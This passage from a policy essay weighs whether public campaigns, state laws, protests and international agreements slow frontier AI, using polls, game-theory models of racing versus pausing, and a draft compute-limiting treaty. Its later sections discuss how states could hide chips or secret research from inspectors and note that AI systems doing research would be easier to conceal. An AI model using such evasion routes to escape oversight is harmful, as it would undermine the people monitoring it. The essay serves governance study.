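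The penalties are small compared with the rewards of racing. New York's law applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. These laws may still be useful, because regulators and customers cannot punish careless developers without knowing who they are.

In 2025 some members of Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Senator Bernie Sanders has since pushed for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, but neither has become law. European governments postponed some of the main duties in the EU's AI Act until December 2027 and August 2028.

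The American government held up several models in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials acted under few published rules and because of what the models could do. There is little sign that petitions or protests influenced them. The orders affected when customers could use the models but may not have slowed the training of new ones.

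Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which makes a stronger federal law more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, even though the industry's main network had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring.

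Campaigns against data centres have achieved more visible results. More than 800 local groups in 49 states oppose the centres, mostly because of water use, electricity bills and noise. A petition with about 1,800 signatures ended a project in one Pennsylvania town. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

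Those totals exaggerate the effect on AI, because they count delays as well as cancellations, and companies can often build elsewhere. The campaigns resemble the freeway revolts, in which people organised easily because a road threatened their own street. A shortage of sites could eventually slow AI development, but spending on data centres has kept rising.

### What the polls show

Americans have favoured caution about AI ever since the first letter.

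| Date | Pollster | Proposal or opinion | Americans who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| 2025 | Gallup | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
| May 2026 | Gallup | Opposition to data centres near their own community | About 70% |

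The wording affects the answers. Few people would reject a rule described as protecting their safety and data, and the Future of Life Institute was campaigning for the ban it polled people about. None of the questions covers what people would give up. As with climate change, people can broadly agree but have little willingness to act.

The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Differences between surveys might explain part of this large drop. But Transformer notes that every demographic group in Seismic's 2025 poll also ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Both findings predate the incidents of summer 2026, so concern may have risen again. They are still awkward for campaigners, because concern fell during years of prominent warnings about losing control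 of AI.

Public opinion of AI has not improved, however. In a recent NBC News poll, American voters had a worse overall opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Their main worries about AI concern jobs, children and surveillance.

### Outside appeals, employees and incidents

The timing suggests that outside appeals did little by themselves. Developers ignored the letters of 2023 and 2025, and a few hundred protesters could not threaten companies with hundreds of millions of customers. Public anger mattered more once it reached politicians. Amodei's September essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

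An AI company depends on scarce researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire, so its employees have more power over it than most protesters do. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity. Amodei's essay followed within days, though Berkowitz notes that it was not necessarily a direct response.

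The July incident is the clearest cause of OpenAI's pause, since Altman attributed the pause to it. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind: the incident, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In June, before the incident became public, Anthropic had already called for a way to pause, so the incident cannot explain the whole change. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

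The most likely explanation is that the incidents made OpenAI stop and check its systems, while employees and the prospect of regulation pushed both companies towards broader commitments. The arguments for slowing down were already familiar when executives suddenly wanted to do so, and outside campaigners may deserve credit for that. But campaigners had made those arguments for years without much effect on the companies' conduct.

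### Whether calls to slow down serve the companies

Critics say that companies ask for a slowdown when it suits them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to pace it. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if the concern is genuine. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Readers quoted by 凤凰网 were as cynical about OpenAI, and one accused it of wanting a freeze before it ran out of money.

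David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's November delay partly meets that challenge. No law required the delay and Google had not promised to match it, but it was short and came only after the share sale.

Amodei's proposals are better judged by their content than by his motives. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits just because they comply with the rules. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also restrict the leaders more than companies trying to catch up. But a rich company can afford mandatory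 testing more easily than a small one, and limits on chip exports would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Mowshowitz has a different objection, which applies even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic aims to set an example that other companies will copy. Amodei says this works best when Anthropic leads, but concedes that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, so the example may not justify the extra speed.

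### Degrees of effect

| Appeal or measure | Degree of effect so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Unchanged | No leading developer agreed to it |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Unchanged | Companies kept the same goal |
| Street protests of 2026 | Unchanged | Too small to affect customers, staff or votes |
| Employees' statement and executives' calls | Probably slowed, by weeks | Delays at two companies, with other causes |
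| Outside evaluators and published measures | Possibly made safer | More scrutiny, but no agreed limit |
| State laws | Possibly made safer | They require disclosure and, later, audits |
| Campaigns against data centres | Slowed or redirected locally | Companies can build elsewhere |

Even *slowed* may overstate the effect on the frontier as a whole. A delay at one company postpones the next advance only if that company would have reached it first, and by no more than its lead. If Anthropic is two weeks ahead of Google and waits six weeks, Google gets there first and the advance comes only two weeks late. For it to come six weeks late, Google would have to wait too.

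## Whether AI resembles the technologies that were limited

Supporters of the three views of public appeals cite different precedents for AI. Those who think appeals cannot stop a profitable technology cite electricity and computing, which no country kept out for long. Those who think public pressure works cite GM crops and cancelled geoengineering tests, and those who trust only binding rules cite CFCs. AI has something in common with all of these, so the best comparison depends on which features make a technology hard to limit.

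### The general-purpose argument

*AI and the Economy* (2026) gives three tests for a general-purpose technology: many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it works well with other innovations. According to that paper, AI already passes all three. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) is more cautious, citing research that suggests AI may pass them soon.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, concludes from this category that AI will spread whatever anyone does, because empires that shut out the printing press or foreign manufactures eventually gave in. Harrison, whose study of activism was partly a reply to Suleyman, thinks a technology's economic role is a poor guide to whether people can restrain it, and that it matters more who is building it and why others object. A handful of very rich companies build frontier AI while the United States and China compete,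 whereas individual tinkerers such as Alexander Graham Bell and Carl Benz produced many earlier general-purpose technologies. The Luddites objected because they wanted to protect their jobs, while groups such as PauseAI mainly fear a future catastrophe.

The contrast between AI's developers and the tinkerers behind earlier technologies is weak. Edison and Westinghouse ran rival electricity companies within a few years of the first power stations, and armed forces paid for many early computers. A few producers are easier to restrain than many, but rivalry between states makes any restraint harder, so the difference doesn't clearly help campaigners.

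A better reason to doubt the comparison is that "general-purpose" describes how people use a technology, and most proposals to pause AI would not stop people using it. Offices could keep using their current models while nobody trained stronger ones. This has no close parallel in electricity. The category still matters because continuous improvement is one of its three tests, and a pause would give up that improvement.

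### AI beside four earlier technologies

| | Cars | Fossil fuels | GM crops | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Dozens | Thousands | A few seed companies | Fairly few | A handful, mostly in two countries |
| Substitutes | Public transport and bicycles, in cities | Solar, wind, nuclear | Conventional seed | Other chemicals, once developed | Existing models, for present uses |
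| Lock-in | High | Very high | Low in Europe | Moderate | Growing for existing models, low for future ones |
| Visibility of harm | High | Gradual but measurable | Little harm shown | Low until 1985 | Some incidents, no catastrophe |
| Who bears it | Road users, neighbours | Everyone | Disputed | Everyone | Everyone, including developers |
| Monitoring | Easy | Fairly easy | Easy | Easy | Easy for huge sites, hard for small ones |
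| Rivalry between states | Mild | Strong over energy supplies | Trade disputes | Mild | Intense |

The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than the table suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Limiting coal would require monitoring many more sites than limiting AI chips would.

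American companies also have far more computing capacity than Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. It expects the gap to stay wide until at least 2030, at first mainly because China makes too little fast memory. A large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, while the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis holds about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

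Chinese models trail American ones by much less than those figures suggest. Amodei estimates the gap at 6 to 12 months. A country with fewer chips can learn a great deal from the leader's earlier work, so controlling chips slows a rival less than it might seem.

Lock-in to AI is growing fast. In 2023, Harrison called AI less entrenched than fossil fuels, partly because it had hundreds of millions of users rather than billions. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. However, those people depend on existing models, not on models that have yet to be trained.

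### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium usually say that each state gains by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when that is false. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 and 2025 letters.

In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of *C*. A state that wins by racing keeps control with probability *s*, which is set at 0.85 based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing always keeps control.

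Racing also makes a state more likely to win. Let *P* be its chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The speed gained by racing is *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1

The product (1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*)) is the share of a racer's victories due to racing. Dividing by 1 − *s* compares that gain with the risk the state takes to get it.

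Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with *σ* at 0.1. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formula then gives 1.6, so a state should pause alongside its rival if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the rival races, a similar formula gives 8.9. Between those values each state does best by matching the other, as in Grace's game. With *C* at 5, for example, the payoffs are:

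| You | Your rival | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pauses | 0.50 |
| Race | Pauses | 0.08 |
| Race | Races | −0.33 |
| Pause | Races | −0.43 |

A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause, because it has more to gain from racing. If its rival has a 73% chance of winning on equal terms, the weaker state will join a pause only if *C* is at least 2.8. A smaller prize or greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier. Doubling *σ* halves the threshold of 1.6 to about 0.8.

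These thresholds are low. Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would put *C* far above 8.9, so a government that accepted the model's 15% risk should pause whatever its rival did. No government has paused, most likely because leaders think the risk is much smaller.

The model understates how much that belief matters, because it uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained. A leader might well believe that racing is both fast and fairly safe. If the risk is 1% and the speed advantage stays the same, the 1.6 rises to about 38. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the danger are rising, citing the letters, polls and safety institutes of 2023 to 2025. But President Trump dismissed the danger in September 2026, which shows that a president's opinion can differ widely from expert opinion.

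The model also leaves out the downsides of delay and the possibility that either state could promise to pause and then race in secret.

### How an agreement weakens as computing grows

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan studies cheating by asking how long two countries would keep an agreement to pause if their data centres kept growing.

In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances and has less left to learn from them as the gap closes.

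If both countries stop improving their AI, their computing capacity still doubles every six months. In the model, this doubles their potential research speed every year. A country that starts cheating late in the pause begins with the same AI systems as one that cheated early, but has more chips. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

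Inspectors have to catch cheating within that time. A country's payoff is 2.5 if it complies and 3.2 if it cheats undetected, but only 1 if its rival finds out in time and starts racing again. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Keeping the chance at 32% over a shorter period requires more monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

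| Months into the pause | Months a cheater needs | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs | Payoff from racing | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1 | No |

The agreement can last until month 18.9. If both countries also do the same safety research and let each other check it, it can last until month 25.5. Without that research, but with monitoring at half the cost, it can last until month 31.8. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. An agreement is also ruled out from the start if the follower has as many chips as the leader, in which case the follower would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

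Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. But the assumed growth in computing is realistic. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An agreement could also stop that growth by capping chip production, and the time a cheater needs would then no longer shrink.

With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated would still go undetected 68% of the time. Deterrence also requires a believable threat to resume racing. If a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in the scenario behind Gan's figures, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. Safety research would make the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement could then hold only until month 10.4. Under Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI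 Futures Project, the United States and China would pause for five years.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition intended to include most other countries, and both would sit on the council that governs it.

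The draft would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴, and anyone using more than 10²² would need approval and be monitored. Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

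Verification would begin with members declaring their chips, and intelligence agencies would look for any left undeclared. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, together worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At typical efficiency, that many chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would check whether the monitored chips were running existing models or training new ones, and track new chips from the factory.

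The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable. Without such a ban, better methods would undo the limit on chips, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs a million chips today would need about 4,000 in five years.

Research is much harder to police than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and AI systems that screen a company's code. Some have precedents. For example, American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978.

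*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building more of the control into the hardware. Chips might block training beyond a set amount, or stop working unless their owner renewed a licence. Some of this hardware is not ready, and neither proposal assumes that governments are now willing to sign.

### Secret development

A treaty would be hard to trust if a country could hide a project. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling much like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government concealed it.

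The draft allows 16 chips, far fewer than the 10,000 that satellites can find. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's upper training limit in about three days.

The usual reply is that inspectors could trace chips rather than depend on satellites. Epoch AI has used public sources to trace the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and governments could trace more. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would have less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so it could break the rules without coming close to superintelligence. This reply is good for the first years of a treaty, but it becomes weaker if research continues in secret and superintelligence comes to require fewer chips.

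Secret research could start with very little equipment. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, too few for any known technique to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the work, and most would probably stop if it became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. AI systems that do the research themselves would weaken this argument, because they are easier to copy and hide than people.

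### China, power and lost benefits

Many American critics expect any pause to benefit China. Roussel and colleagues quote one who says that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and who notes that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence. This is a sound objection to an American pause, but it has less force against a treaty that binds both countries, provided that each can check whether the other is complying.

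China's government may not be racing to build artificial general intelligence. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to make use of AI instead. If so, they would give up less by signing a treaty, but they might also see little reason to accept foreign inspectors. China is also short of chips, so a treaty would help it by stopping the United States from pulling further ahead, but Chinese leaders might suspect that the treaty was meant to keep them behind.

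A treaty could also concentrate power. Governments would know where every large group of chips was and monitor researchers, and two of them would dominate the council. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because ten or fewer people might control an obedient superintelligence. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away or impossible, the treaty would create the surveillance without preventing anything.

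The draft's supporters also concede that a pause would give up benefits. Better models might cure diseases sooner, and some people would die waiting. Part of the loss is avoidable, since *AI and the Economy* predicts that the greatest gains from general-purpose technologies will come from the further innovations they make possible, and companies still have much to build on existing models. Whether a pause is worth the remaining loss depends mainly on the danger. Pausing for several years is a small sacrifice if it guards against a 10% chance of extinction, but a large one if the chance is one in a million.

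### Facts that would settle the comparison

Much of this disagreement is about facts that people could find out. The most important is how much computing power a dangerous model needs. If such a model always takes hundreds of thousands of chips, inspectors could watch AI developers much as they watched CFC factories. If a few hundred chips become enough, AI will be more like the encryption software that the United States failed to contain in the 1990s.

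Governments could also test their ability to detect cheating before signing a treaty. One government could hide 10,000 chips on its own territory and invite another's inspectors to find them. If inspectors repeatedly succeeded in such tests, that would answer much of the objection about secret projects. If they kept failing, a treaty would need a different kind of limit.

The value of the next model also matters. If customers will pay only a little more for it than for the current one, existing models are a good substitute and companies lose little by pausing, just as European supermarkets lost little by dropping GM ingredients. If each new model brings a large commercial or military advantage, AI is more like fossil fuels or nuclear weapons.

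Finally, it matters whether American and Chinese leaders believe that losing control of AI would harm their own countries. The United States restricted CFCs partly because it expected to benefit even if no other country restricted them. Speeches are poor evidence of such a belief because leaders give nothing up by making them. Either government would provide stronger evidence by delaying one of its own military AI projects or letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centres.
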